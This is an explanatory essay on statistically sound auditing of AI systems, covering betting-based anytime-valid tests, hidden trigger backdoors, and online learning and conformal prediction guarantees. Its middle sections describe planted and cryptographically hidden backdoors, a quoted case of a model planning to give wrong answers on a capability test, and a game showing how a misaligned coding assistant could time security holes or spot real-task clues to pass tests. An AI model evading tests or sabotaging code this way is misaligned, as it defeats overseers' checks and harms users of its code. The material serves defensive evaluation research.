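People who test AI systems often try a few cases, see where the system struggles, try more cases like those, and stop when they are satisfied. According to *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026), practitioners often build test sets of only 10 to 50 cases this way, because grading answers can be slow and expensive. This finds failures efficiently, but ordinary confidence statements don't account for a tester who adapts.

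### Stopping and choosing by results

Suppose an auditor wants to show that a system fails more than 1% of the time. The auditor usually computes a p-value, the probability of getting at least as many failures as observed if the true failure rate were exactly 1%. If the p-value is 5% or less, the auditor concludes that the failure rate is above 1%. When the number of tests is fixed in advance, the auditor has at most a 5% chance of wrongly reaching this conclusion about a system whose failure rate is 1%.

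An auditor who recalculates the p-value after every test gets more chances to be wrong. The p-value falls to 5% or less if one failure occurs in the first five tests, two in the first 35, or three in the first 82. For a system with a flaw rate of exactly 1%, the chance that at least one of these happens is about 11%, and it rises with further testing. It approaches 100% if the auditor never stops testing, as *Continuous Monitoring of A/B Tests without Pain* (2016) points out for tests of this kind.

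Statisticians have warned against this since the 1940s, and one called it "sampling to a foregone conclusion", but the practice is still common. Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, cite an anonymous survey of over 2,000 psychologists, 56% of whom admitted to checking whether their results were significant before deciding whether to collect more data. Companies do the same when they compare two versions of a web page and watch the results on a dashboard. Johari and Pekelis (2015), in *Always Valid Inference*, call ordinary p-values "wholly unreliable" for users who do this.

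Choosing cases by their results causes a similar error. Suppose the auditor tries ten cases in each of 50 topics and finds two failures in one topic. At a true rate of 1%, two or more failures in ten tests have a probability of only 0.4%, so the topic looks bad. But if all 50 topics have a rate of 1%, the chance that at least one looks this bad is 19%. The auditor can't use the overall share of failures to estimate the flaw rate in ordinary use either, because searching for hard cases raises that share.

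### Betting against the system

Testing by betting lets the auditor do all of this and still keep the chance of a false alarm to at most 5%. The auditor tests the hypothesis that every available case fails with a probability of at most 1%. If the system always gives the same answer to the same input, each case has to be a random draw from some category, such as tax questions, because a fixed input fails either always or never.

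The auditor starts with one unit of play money and bets on each test. A failure multiplies the auditor's wealth by 20.8, and a pass multiplies it by 0.8. If the case fails with a probability of exactly 1%, the expected factor is

0.01 × 20.8 + 0.99 × 0.8 = 0.208 + 0.792 = 1.

The bet is therefore fair at 1%, and below 1% the auditor loses on average. This holds for each bet, whatever has happened before, so the auditor can use all earlier results to pick the next case or decide whether to continue. The auditor only has to pick the case and the stake before seeing the result. At exactly 1%, the auditor's wealth is a martingale.

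Three passes reduce the wealth to 0.51. If the fourth case fails, it rises to 10.6, and two more passes bring it down to 6.8. A second failure then raises it to 142. The auditor rejects the hypothesis once the wealth reaches 20, because of a result that the French mathematician Jean Ville published in 1939. If the hypothesis is true,

P(wealth ever reaches 20) ≤ 1/20.

To see why, suppose the auditor stops on reaching 20. The bets are fair or worse, so the expected wealth at any time is at most 1. Wealth can't be negative, so if the probability of reaching 20 were above 5%, the expected wealth would exceed 20 × 5% = 1, which is impossible.

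The 5% limit covers the whole audit, however long it lasts, so it still holds when the auditor looks at the results after every test. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) reports simulated surveys in which nothing had any effect. Checking ordinary p-values after every ten respondents produced far too many false findings, while a method with this kind of guarantee kept them below 5%.

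Wealth of this kind is an e-process, a running measure of evidence whose expected value is at most 1 whenever the auditor stops, if the hypothesis is true. If the money for grading runs out when wealth is at 6.8, the auditor can report that figure as modest evidence against the hypothesis, and a colleague can continue betting from there. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (Ramdas and Wang, 2024) proves that every test that limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% under continuous checking is equivalent to waiting for some e-process to reach 20, so every such test is a form of betting.

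### Choosing the stake

The two factors come from the formula 1 + λ(Z − 0.01), where Z is 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass, and the stake λ is 20. Any stake from 0 to 100 gives a valid test. But at 100, a single pass leaves the auditor with nothing to bet, however many failures follow.

A stake of 20 suits a category in which about a fifth of cases fail, where the auditor's wealth reaches 20 after between 7 and 14 tests on average. But each failure offsets only about 13.6 passes, so the wealth tends to shrink in a category where 5% of cases fail, even though 5% is five times the permitted rate. Factors of 5 for a failure and 0.96 for a pass would work better there, and the wealth would reach 20 after between 72 and 112 tests on average. The stake doesn't affect the protection against false alarms, but a badly chosen one can make the auditor miss a real problem.

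Flexible stopping does not have to make tests longer. Ramdas and Wang compare two ways to distinguish a fair coin from one that lands heads 60% of the time, with both kinds of error limited to about 5%. The best test with a fixed number of tosses needs 280. A sequential test that is abandoned when its wealth falls to 0.05 needs about 138 tosses on average if the coin is fair and 139 if it is biased.

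When the wealth reaches 20, the auditor has evidence that the system fails more than 1% of the time on some of the cases tried. The flaw rate in ordinary use may be well below 1%, since the auditor was looking for the worst cases. If the wealth stays low, the system may be good, or the auditor may have looked in the wrong places or chosen a poor stake.

### Two opposed hypotheses

Zhou and colleagues deal with both outcomes by running two bets. They call a group of cases a failure mode if it makes up at least a given share of use (5% in their experiments) and the system's accuracy on it is below a threshold. The "model's null" is the hypothesis that no failure mode exists, and rejecting it means that the system has failed the audit. The "auditor's null" is the hypothesis that the auditor will find a failure mode within a budget of m tests and test only failing groups from then on. Rejecting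 it means that the system has passed.

To test the model's null hypothesis, the auditor picks a group, draws a case from it at random and bets that the model will fail. Suppose the threshold is 85% and the auditor suspects that accuracy in the group is 60%. The probability of a failure is 40% if the auditor is right and 15% if accuracy is at the threshold, so a failure multiplies the auditor's wealth by 40/15, or 2.67. A pass multiplies it by 60/85, or 0.71. The most effective version in the experiments adjusts the suspected accuracy as results come in. It also reserves some wealth for bets that start later, so that losses during an early search don't use it all up.

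To test the auditor's null, the auditor bets on passes from test m onward. Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid method can do better than chance before test m, because an auditor who is about to find a failure mode can have the same record as one who never will. With a threshold of 85%, even the largest possible bet needs 19 passes in a row to reach 20, so if m is 40, a system can't pass the audit before test 58.

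The two hypotheses can't both be true, so each test can use the full 5% error limit. But they can both be false if a failure mode exists and the auditor doesn't find it. The system then deserves to fail, but it can correctly pass this auditor's audit.

### Experiments with an automated auditor

In their first experiment, Zhou and colleagues simulated a system that answers GPQA, a set of 448 difficult questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Its simulated accuracy in biology and physics was at or above the 85% threshold. In chemistry, it ranged from 25–40% in the worst version to 92–96% in a version with no failure mode. The auditor could grade up to 250 answers and retrained a small neural network after each one to predict which questions the system would get wrong.

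This adaptive auditor found failure modes much more often than auditors who followed a plan fixed in advance, who often passed systems that had one. An auditor needed only 15 to 25 answers to prove a failure mode if it knew from the start where the failures were. When there was no failure mode, no auditor reported one, and most audits ended in a pass. The more adaptive auditors needed considerably more answers to pass a system, because they kept finding the groups with the lowest accuracy.

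The second experiment used a real system that extracts information about patients' social circumstances, such as housing and drug use, from clinical notes. Human experts had labelled 81 notes in 28 categories, giving 2,268 comparisons. The system agreed with the experts 88% of the time overall, above the 83% threshold, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across categories, and 11 fell below the threshold. The two worst categories made up 7% of the comparisons and averaged 63%, so the system had a failure mode. The auditor was not told which categories were weak but learned to concentrate on them. The adaptive bet needed fewer graded answers than any other bet except that of an auditor who already knew some of the weak categories.

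### When passing certifies the system

A pass certifies that the system has no failure mode only if the auditor is "asymptotically consistent", meaning that its choices eventually settle on groups below the threshold whenever a failure mode exists. Zhou and colleagues prove that, for such an auditor, the two hypotheses become exact opposites as the budget m grows without limit.

Consistency is easy to achieve in principle, because an auditor who samples at random and fits a suitable model to the results will eventually locate any failure mode. But that may take far longer than any real audit, and the theorem gives no number of tests after which a pass can be trusted. The fixed plans, for example, passed flawed systems after 250 tests. Even a perfect auditor would certify nothing about groups that make up less than 5% of use.

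### Triggers that random tests miss

Rare groups matter if they become common after the test. In *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, Srivastava (2026) studies unsafe models that behave exactly like safe ones except on some "trigger" inputs. A trigger appears with probability ε in the test and δ in use, and the tester sees only inputs and outputs.

Suppose ε is 0.0001 and the tester draws m = 1,000 inputs at random. The expected number of triggers among them, mε, is 0.1, and the chance of drawing none is 0.9999^1000, or 90.5%. In that case the results are the same as for a safe model. Srivastava proves that any estimate of the average loss in use must have an expected error of at least

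(δL / 4) × (1 − ε)^m

for either the safe or the unsafe model, where L is the difference in loss between triggers and other inputs. If the unsafe model always fails on triggers and never otherwise, L is 1. If every input in use is a trigger, δ is also 1, and the expected error is at least 23 percentage points. A more careful version of his calculation doubles this to 45, which is close to the 50 points that a tester would get by always guessing 50%.

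The zero-failure bound of 0.3% remains correct for the test distribution. But triggers are 10,000 times as likely in use, so multiplying the bound by the largest density ratio gives a limit above 100%, which is useless. The tester would need about 30,000 random inputs to have a 95% chance of drawing at least one trigger.

All of this can happen without a hostile designer. In one of Srivastava's examples, a self-driving car is tested on roads that rarely have snow and then sold to someone who lives where it snows constantly.

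### Why a hidden trigger needs a secret

An adaptive tester could simply take the car to the snow. To defeat such testers, Srivastava scatters the triggers with a random hash function, which makes each input a trigger with a probability of ε and gives the tester no pattern to follow. Whatever the tester learns from earlier answers, each new input still has a probability of ε of being a trigger, so the chance of finding one in m tries is at most mε. The expected error of any estimate, in the worst case, is then at least

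(εL / 4) × (1 − mε).

With the same numbers, this is 0.002 percentage points, about 10,000 times smaller than the limit for random testing with δ = 1. The limit is so low because users will rarely meet the scattered triggers that the tester will probably miss. For any distribution of inputs chosen without knowledge of the hash function, the probability of a trigger is ε on average.

Triggers can be common in use and still hidden from an adaptive tester only if something steers inputs towards them using information the tester lacks, since otherwise the tester could steer towards them too. Srivastava gives an example based on a trapdoor one-way function, which is easy to calculate but infeasible to reverse without a secret key. Someone with the key can turn every input into a trigger, while a tester without it has practically no chance of producing one. His proof also requires that the tester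 can't calculate the function. Under that condition, a long random password would work as well as the trapdoor function.

A password can't keep a trigger hidden from a tester who can read the model's code. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) use stronger cryptography to hide a trigger, or backdoor, from a client who pays someone else to train a model. Their first method works for any model and relies on digital signatures, which only the holder of a private key can produce but anyone with the public key can check. The backdoor activates when the input contains a valid signature. A tester who sees only inputs and outputs can't distinguish the altered model from the original in any feasible amount of time, however they choose the inputs.

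The second method hides the backdoor even from someone who has the weights and the training data. It works only for certain learning algorithms based on random features. The dishonest trainer uses the agreed algorithm and data, and tampers only with the random numbers. Both results depend on standard but unproven cryptographic assumptions.

Some backdoors can't be hidden this well. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attackers who can influence a model only through the labels on its training examples. For the attack to work, ordinary training must be able to learn the trigger rule from those labels. A defender with equally many labelled examples can then repeat the training and learn the rule too. In experiments on four language models, a simple secret rule became learnable for attacker and defender together, and neither could learn a cryptographically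 hard rule. But the defender needs examples of triggers, which a tester who has never seen the backdoor activate doesn't have.

### Systems that recognise a test

A system can also behave differently in use because it recognises when someone is testing it. Volkswagen's diesel cars switched to a low-emission mode during official tests. HP printers accepted other companies' ink cartridges at first but rejected them months later, after a firmware update. In *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) use these examples to argue that test designers should expect the same from advanced AI systems.

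Such behaviour can arise without anyone programming it. Researchers who bred digital organisms tried to keep them from reproducing too fast by measuring their reproduction in test episodes. The organisms evolved to reproduce slowly in those episodes and fast everywhere else. Kovařík and colleagues also quote the reasoning of Claude 3.7, a language model from 2025, in a test whose documents stated that a high biology score would prevent its release. The model planned to give wrong answers, then concluded that this was probably a test of its ethics and gave the right ones.

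They analyse the problem with a game in which a company gives a coding assistant 1,000 test tasks and, if it passes them all, uses it for 10,000 real ones. The company thinks there is a 50% chance that the assistant is misaligned, meaning it aims to insert security holes into the code. If a misaligned assistant inserted holes in a fixed 1% of tasks, it would pass all the tests with probability 0.99^1000, so after a clean run the odds that the assistant is misaligned would be less than 1 in 20,000.

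A strategic assistant would choose a lower rate. Suppose it can't tell tests from real tasks and gains nothing from tasks it does honestly. It then picks the rate p that maximises the expected number of holes in real code,

(1 − p)^1000 × 10,000p.

The assistant's best choice is p = 1/1001. It then has a 37% chance of passing, after which it inserts about ten holes. A clean run therefore reduces the company's estimate that the assistant is misaligned only from 50% to 27%. The tests still limit the damage, because whatever rate the assistant picks, the expected number of holes is at most about 3.7, counting the runs in which the company catches it. Ten times as many tests would reduce this limit to about 0.37.

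An assistant that always recognises a test can pass every time and insert a hole in each of the 10,000 real tasks. It can also avoid detection without recognising tests, if some real tasks contain a clue that never appears in a test, such as a reference to a recent event. If 10% of real tasks contain such a clue, the assistant can work honestly unless it sees one, pass any number of tests, and insert about 1,000 holes. Tasks with the clue have an infinite density ratio, like the slides from a scanner that was missing from the test. Such clues also make adaptive auditing riskier, because an auditor who searches for unusual cases may submit inputs that are easier to recognise as tests.

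A random audit of finished real tasks, like the audit of incoming requests, gives the assistant no such clue. At an audit rate of 1%, an assistant that inserts 1,000 holes would have about a 0.004% chance of escaping detection. This works only if the reviewers can recognise a hole. Kovařík and colleagues extend their game to let the assistant do harm that the company can't distinguish from honest work. In that version, a misaligned assistant never works honestly, and more tests don't reveal the harm.

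## A forecaster facing an arbitrary sequence: regret bounds

Goodfellow concluded that models will have to keep changing during use. Online learning, a branch of learning theory, studies such systems. A forecaster receives an input, predicts the answer, learns the correct answer and adjusts before the next input arrives. Theorists prove a limit on how many mistakes it can make on any sequence of inputs, including one that an opponent has chosen, instead of estimating how often it fails on random inputs.

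The simplest version is prediction with expert advice. Suppose a mail filter has to label each message as fraudulent or genuine and can use 16 fixed rules. Each rule is called an expert, even if it is inaccurate. After the filter labels a message, the recipient reveals the correct label. The senders can write whatever they like, and they may know the rules and the filter's method.

### When one expert is always right

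Suppose one of the N experts never makes a mistake, but the filter doesn't know which. It could follow any expert with a clean record until that expert errs, then switch to another. Wu, Grama and Szpankowski (2026), in *Online Universal Learning from Information-theoretic Perspective*, show that this can work badly, because each mistake may eliminate only one expert. With 16 experts, the filter could make 15 mistakes.

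The halving method takes a majority vote among all the experts with clean records. Whenever the filter is wrong, at least half of the voters were wrong too, and they lose their vote. After m mistakes, at most N/2^m voters remain. The perfect expert is always among them, so N/2^m is at least 1, which means

m ≤ log₂ N.

The filter makes at most four mistakes with 16 experts and at most 19 with a million, however many messages arrive. Goodfellow's test set attack, which resubmits a message the filter got wrong, fails here because every expert remaining after a mistake labels that message correctly.

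### When every expert makes mistakes

If no expert is perfect, halving eventually eliminates all of them. Thomas Cover showed in 1965 that an adversary who knows a deterministic forecaster's method can then make it wrong every time, by working out each prediction and making the opposite answer correct. For example, a sender could defeat a filter by always writing "Your invoice is attached" and deciding whether the invoice is real only after working out what the filter will do.

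Such a sequence is hard for the experts too, so they are a reasonable benchmark for the filter. The forecaster's regret is its total loss minus the total loss of the best fixed choice in a comparison class on the same sequence. Here the total loss is the number of mistakes, and the comparison class is the set of experts.

Even by this standard, deterministic forecasters can do badly. Suppose there are two experts, one that calls every message fraudulent and one that calls every message genuine. One of them is right at least half the time, so over 10,000 messages the better expert makes at most 5,000 mistakes. Cover's adversary causes a deterministic filter to make 10,000, so its regret is at least 5,000. A deterministic filter that takes a weighted vote can limit its mistakes to slightly more than twice the best expert's, plus a term that grows with ln N. The filter has to randomise to remove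 the factor of two.

### Exponential weights

The standard randomised method starts every expert with a weight of 1. For each message, the filter picks an expert at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and follows its advice. When the correct label arrives, the filter multiplies the weight of every wrong expert by e^(−η), where η is a small positive number called the learning rate.

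To limit the number of mistakes, follow the total weight W. Let p be the share of the weight held by experts that are wrong about the current message, which is also the probability that the filter is wrong. The new total weight is

W · (1 − p + p e^(−η)) ≤ W · e^(−ηp + η²/8).

The inequality is known as Hoeffding's lemma and is a step in the proof of Hoeffding's inequality. The total weight starts at N, so after T messages it is at most N · e^(−ηP + η²T/8), where P is the sum of all the probabilities p. But the total can't be smaller than the weight of the best expert, which is e^(−ηM) if that expert made M mistakes. Taking logarithms and dividing by η gives

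P ≤ M + (ln N)/η + ηT/8.

P is the expected number of mistakes. A larger η reduces the second term on the right but increases the third, and η = √(8 ln N / T) makes their sum as small as possible. The regret is then at most

√(T ln N / 2).

With 16 experts and 10,000 messages, this limit on the regret is about 118. If the best expert makes 500 mistakes, the filter makes at most 618 on average. A million experts would raise the limit only to 263. As a share of the messages, the limit for 16 experts falls from 1.2% over 10,000 messages to 0.12% over a million.

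### Where the randomness comes from

This argument contains no assumption about how the messages or labels arise. The inequality for a single message holds for every p between 0 and 1, so the inequality for the whole sequence holds whatever the senders do. The only probabilities come from the filter's own random choices, just as the audit of incoming requests relied on the auditor's coin.

The one condition is that the correct label must not depend on the filter's current random choice. *Agnostic Online Learning* (Ben-David, Pál and Shalev-Shwartz, 2009) therefore requires the environment to fix each label before the forecaster predicts, or at least independently of the prediction. An adaptive adversary may see all earlier choices, because they contain no information about the next one. If the adversary can predict the next choice, Cover's attack works again.

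The bound of 118 applies to the expected number of mistakes, but the actual number is unlikely to be much higher. The number of mistakes so far, minus the sum of their probabilities, is a martingale. By the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality, this difference is below about 122 after 10,000 messages with 95% confidence, in which case the filter makes at most about 240 more mistakes than the best expert.

### The mistake tree

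The bound depends on the number of experts, so it gives no limit when there are infinitely many. The threshold rules from the halving attack, which answer "yes" to every number that is at most b, are one such infinite class. In 1988, Nick Littlestone found a better measure than the number of experts for the setting where some rule in the class is always right.

His measure uses a tree of questions. The adversary asks about the input at the root, and the next input depends on whether the correct answer is "yes" or "no". A tree counts only if every path through it is consistent with some rule in the class. For thresholds, the adversary can start with 0.5:

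| Correct answer for 0.5 | Next number | Correct answer | A threshold that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 0.75 | yes | 0.8 |
| yes | 0.75 | no | 0.6 |
| no | 0.25 | yes | 0.3 |
| no | 0.25 | no | 0.1 |

An adversary can use this tree to force two mistakes on any deterministic forecaster. The adversary declares each prediction wrong and follows the branch for the opposite answer, and some threshold still agrees with all the answers it gave. The Littlestone dimension of a class is the depth of the deepest complete tree of this kind.

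If the dimension is d, the adversary can force d mistakes, and Littlestone's algorithm never makes more. For each new input, the algorithm divides the rules that are still possible into those that answer "yes" and those that answer "no". It calculates the Littlestone dimension of each group and predicts the answer of the group with the larger dimension. If that answer is wrong, only the other group remains, and its dimension is at least 1 lower than the dimension before the split. If it weren't lower, both groups would have trees of the full depth, and putting the new input above those two trees would make a tree one level deeper than the dimension allows. The algorithm can therefore make at most d mistakes. Randomising doesn't help much, since an adversary can still force d/2 mistakes on average.

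Thresholds on the real numbers have mistake trees of every depth, because the adversary can keep halving the range of possible thresholds. Their Littlestone dimension is therefore infinite, although their VC dimension is 1. The two differ because the points in a mistake tree can depend on earlier answers, while the VC dimension uses a fixed set of points.

In *On Martingale Extensions of Vapnik–Chervonenkis Theory with Applications to Online Learning*, Rakhlin and Sridharan say the difficulty arises because the adversary has infinite precision while each answer gives the forecaster only one bit. Limited precision makes the dimension finite. For 64-bit numbers it is 64, so a forecaster can find the right threshold with at most 64 mistakes.

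Exact values are harder to find for slightly richer classes. Daga and Ramu (2026), in *How many mistakes does it take to learn an interval?*, calculate them for rules that answer "yes" between two endpoints. The obvious strategy of waiting for a "yes" and then searching for each endpoint by halving is not optimal, because an adversary can force one extra mistake for 50,847 of the domain sizes below 100,000. They checked their formulas with the proof checker Lean.

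### When some mistakes are worse than others

The Littlestone dimension counts all mistakes equally. *Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) studies a case where one kind of mistake is usually worse than the other. A verifier checks a language model's written reasoning step by step, and the model may respond to the verdicts, so the steps don't come from a fixed distribution. Accepting a faulty step lets the model build on an error, while rejecting a correct one often just means asking the model to try again.

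They give the verifier a budget of faulty steps that it may accept, and define a version of the Littlestone dimension that gives the smallest possible number of mistakes for each budget. A slightly larger budget can greatly reduce that number. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of step and exactly one is faulty. A verifier that may never accept a faulty step has to reject every kind it hasn't seen before, so it may wrongly reject 999 correct ones. If it may accept one faulty step, it can accept everything until it has accepted a faulty step, which is its only mistake.

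### Online learning and random samples

The Littlestone dimension also determines when a random sample can survive an adaptive supplier. Alon and colleagues prove that the following are equivalent for any class of properties:

- a sample of some fixed size represents the data well for all the properties at once, whatever an adaptive supplier does and however long the stream is;
- a forecaster can keep its average regret per round close to zero in the long run, using the properties as experts;
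- the Littlestone dimension is finite.

A short proof of one direction generalises the halving attack. If the dimension is infinite, there is a mistake tree as deep as the stream is long. Starting at the root, the supplier submits the item at each node, then follows the "yes" branch if the sampler keeps it and the "no" branch if not. At the end, some property in the class holds for every kept item and for none of the others. If the sampler kept 1% of the stream, this property holds for the whole sample but only 1% of the stream.

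In the other direction, Alon and colleagues show that a sample size proportional to (d + ln(1/δ))/ε² is enough, where d is the Littlestone dimension. The formula for data fixed in advance is the same except that it uses the VC dimension. Alon and colleagues' formula can cover infinitely many properties, unlike Ben-Eliezer and Yogev's. For example, properties of the form "the request is exactly this text" have a Littlestone dimension of 1, even if the text can be any length.

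The same work showed that for a class with Littlestone dimension d, the best achievable regret after T rounds is of order √(dT). Ben-David, Pál and Shalev-Shwartz had already proved that the regret can't be of lower order, but the bound for their own algorithm was higher by a factor of about √(ln T).

### Adversaries that can't aim precisely

Real opponents can seldom choose inputs with infinite precision. In *Smoothed Analysis with Adaptive Adversaries*, Haghtalab, Roughgarden and Shetty (2021) study an adversary that sees everything so far but chooses only the distribution from which the next input is drawn. The density of this distribution can be at most 1/σ times the uniform density, so 1/σ bounds the density ratio as B does in the hospital example. At σ = 1 every input is uniformly random, and as σ approaches zero the adversary becomes unrestricted.

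This adversary can't carry out the halving attack for long. If σ is 0.01, no interval of width 0.001 can have a probability above 10%, so once the working range is that narrow, most numbers land outside it. Haghtalab and colleagues prove that the regret is at most of order

√( T d ln(T/(dσ)) ) + d ln(T/(dσ)),

apart from further logarithmic factors, where d is the VC dimension. They also give a lower limit that nearly matches it. A small amount of imprecision therefore makes thresholds learnable again.

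Their proof replaces the adversary's inputs with independent ones. In each round, it draws uniform points one after another and accepts each with probability σ times its density ratio. The first accepted point has exactly the distribution the adversary chose. Overall, each draw has probability σ of being accepted, so with σ = 0.01, a batch of 2,300 draws almost certainly contains an accepted point. With one batch per round, after 10,000 rounds all of the adversary's inputs almost certainly belong to a pool of 23 million independent uniform points, even though the adversary adapted throughout.

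A forecaster that uses exponential weights on a million evenly spaced thresholds between 0 and 1 makes at most 263 more mistakes on average than the best of them. The best possible threshold may fall between two of these, but it then differs from the nearest one only on inputs in that gap, which is one millionth wide. The pool has about 23 points per gap and almost certainly fewer than 65 in any of them. The regret against all thresholds is therefore below 330. An unrestricted adversary could force 5,000 mistakes on average, even when some threshold is right on every input.

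In this example, the forecaster knew that the inputs were spread relative to the uniform distribution. *Agnostic Smoothed Online Learning without Knowledge of the Base Measure* (2024) describes an algorithm whose average regret still goes to zero when the forecaster doesn't know the reference distribution. Without that knowledge, however, a regret of order √(dT/σ) is unavoidable for some classes, and 1/σ is no longer inside a logarithm. *Oracle-Efficient and Parameter-Free Agnostic Smoothed Online Learning* (2026) gives a more practical algorithm whose regret is within a factor of √d of the best possible rate. *Beyond Worst-Case Online Classification* (2025) instead keeps the VC dimension in the bound by relaxing the benchmark that the forecaster has to match.

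Smoothness is a reasonable assumption for sensor readings, which always contain some noise, but a poor one for text, because a user can submit exactly the same message repeatedly.

### What low regret leaves open

Low regret does not guarantee a low error rate. If the best of the 16 experts misclassifies 4,000 of 10,000 messages, the filter may misclassify 4,118. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should Learning Live?*, found this effect in a system that chose between configurations of the language model Qwen3.5-9B for a series of database questions. When the system could change only the prompt, it had lower regret relative to the available configurations than when it could also change the model's parameters, but it failed on more questions because the prompt-only configurations were weaker.

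The bound also doesn't restrict when the extra mistakes happen or how much harm they do. All 118 could come in the first week, or on the most important messages. If a single mistake can do a thousand times as much harm as an ordinary one, the losses have to be rescaled, and the limit on the regret becomes a thousand times as large. This matters for any safety argument that relies on regret, because one catastrophic mistake in 10,000 rounds hardly changes the average.

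The filter also needs feedback, because it can adjust its weights only if somebody supplies the correct labels. Suppose the recipient checks a random 1% of messages, and the filter counts each mistake found in them as 100. The estimated losses are then much noisier, and the standard proof gives a regret of at most √(2T ln N / 0.01). For 16 experts and 10,000 messages, this is about 2,350, compared with 118 when every message is labelled. After a million messages, the bound is about 2.4% of the number of messages, so the filter can still learn, but slowly. If nobody can recognise a mistake, as with the harm in Kovařík and colleagues' last example, the forecaster has nothing to learn from.

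### What other choices would have led to

Regret compares the forecaster with the experts on the sequence that occurred. This is the right comparison if the inputs would have been the same whatever the forecaster did, but Arora and colleagues point out that it loses much of its meaning when the inputs depend on the forecaster's earlier choices.

Suppose a coding agent chooses between two configurations before each task, and its files carry over from one task to the next. For the first task, it chooses a configuration that damages the files so badly that every later task fails with either configuration. Both configurations fail equally often on the damaged files, so the agent has no regret, even though every task would have succeeded if it had used the other configuration from the start.

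Policy regret corrects the comparison by including a choice's effects on later inputs. It is the forecaster's total loss minus the total loss it would have had by making the best fixed choice from the start. In the example, policy regret after T tasks is T − 1, although ordinary regret is zero.

Arora and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee low policy regret against every adaptive adversary. Their proof uses the same trap, in which the adversary picks a first action that the player takes with positive probability p and, if the player takes it, makes every later round a loss. Nothing the player learns later can help, because it chooses its first action before receiving any feedback. The expected policy regret therefore grows in proportion to pT. With two actions, one has probability at least 1/2, so the adversary can force an expected policy regret of (T − 1)/2.

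An adversary can also cause high policy regret without doing permanent damage. Arora and colleagues describe one that copies the calculations of EXP3, a popular algorithm for players who see only the loss of the action they took. The adversary sets the loss of each action equal to the probability that EXP3 gives it. EXP3 ends up spreading its choices evenly and keeps losing at a steady rate, while a player who stuck to any one action would have an average loss that falls towards zero.

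A guarantee is possible if each loss depends only on the current action and the previous m. In Arora and colleagues' method, the player repeats each action for a block of more than m rounds and learns only from the block's average loss. Actions from earlier blocks then affect at most the first m rounds of each block. For a player who chooses among a fixed number of actions and sees only its own losses, this gives a policy regret of order T^(2/3). *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) similarly assumes that opponents respond to a player's last m strategies.

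Kim and colleagues analyse a version of exponential weights that switches less often. After each round, it keeps its current choice with probability e^(−η × loss) and otherwise draws a new one according to the weights. Each switch can affect at most the next m rounds, and the policy regret is at most

2 √( ln N · [T/8 + m(T − 1)] ).

With m = 0, the regret bound is the usual 118 for 16 choices and 10,000 rounds. With m = 10, it rises to about 1,060. The forecaster also needs to know what each configuration would have lost if it had been in use all along, which may require running each one in its own copy of the environment. In their experiments, switching less often reduced losses when a mixed history was harmful but increased them when that history was useful.

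### A long-run guarantee for prediction sets

The coverage guarantees for designed proteins required the engineer to know how the inputs arose. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, guarantee the coverage of prediction sets for every sequence, but only on average over the long run.

Their method adjusts a single number, the nominal miss rate a, which determines how wide the next set is. A smaller a makes the set wider. Suppose the target miss rate is 10%. After each round, the method changes a as follows:

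new a = old a + γ × (0.1 − miss),

where "miss" is 1 if the set failed to contain the answer and 0 if it did contain it. Gibbs and Candès used a step size γ of 0.005, so a falls by 0.0045 after a miss and rises by 0.0005 after a success. Nine successes cancel one miss.

The proof takes only a few lines. If a falls below 0, the set contains every possible answer, so the next round is a success and a rises. If a exceeds 1, the set is empty, so the next round is a miss and a falls. The value of a therefore always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. But a is also its starting value plus γ times the sum of all the terms (0.1 − miss), so that sum can't become large. If a starts at 0.1, then after T rounds

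| average miss rate − 0.1 | ≤ (0.9 + γ) / (γT).

After 10,000 rounds with γ = 0.005, the right-hand side is 1.8 percentage points, so the miss rate is between 8.2% and 11.8%, even if an adversary chose every answer. After 500 rounds it is 36 percentage points, which guarantees very little. A larger γ tightens the bound but makes the width of the sets fluctuate more.

Gibbs and Candès tested the method on forecasts of how much share prices would fluctuate from day to day. With a fixed nominal rate, the sets for the American mortgage company Fannie Mae missed far too often during the 2008 financial crisis. With the adaptive rate, coverage over two-year windows stayed within the range expected from independent misses at 10%. They displayed four stocks on which the fixed method clearly failed, but the adaptive method did well on all 12 they examined.

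### How to reach the target without predicting anything

A forecaster can satisfy the long-run guarantee without looking at the data by outputting a set of every possible answer nine times out of ten and an empty set the tenth time. Its sets are useless, but its miss rate is exactly 10%. Liang, Ren and Chen (2026), in *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction*, use this kind of example to explain how average coverage can be perfect while coverage at each moment is far from the target. They propose adding up the size of the coverage error at each moment, so that sets that are too wide can't make up for sets that are too narrow.

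This stricter measure requires some assumptions about the data. Liang and colleagues assume that the observations are independent, with a distribution that may change at unknown times. Their algorithm restarts learning when its recent coverage moves too far from the target. If the distribution changes abruptly k times, the total error grows roughly as √((k + 1)T), which is nearly the best possible rate.

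Ramalingam, Kiyani and Roth (2025), in *The Relationship between No-Regret Learning and Online Conformal Prediction*, find that low swap regret implies meaningful coverage for arbitrary sequences. Low ordinary regret doesn't, even though Gibbs and Candès' update is closely related to a standard low-regret algorithm. Swap regret groups the rounds by the cut-off the forecaster used and compares the forecaster with the best alternative for each group. Under mild conditions, low swap regret is equivalent to having the right coverage within each group. The forecaster that alternates between sets containing everything and sets containing nothing fails this test, because its coverage is 100% with one cut-off and 0% with the other.

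Protection against arbitrary sequences can also make prediction sets worse when the data turn out to be i.i.d. Over a million rounds, sets that each have exactly a 10% chance of missing will produce 100,000 misses on average, with a standard deviation of 300. Adaptive conformal inference with γ = 0.005 always keeps the total within 181 of 100,000. To stay within that limit, it sometimes has to widen or narrow a good set just to offset earlier luck.

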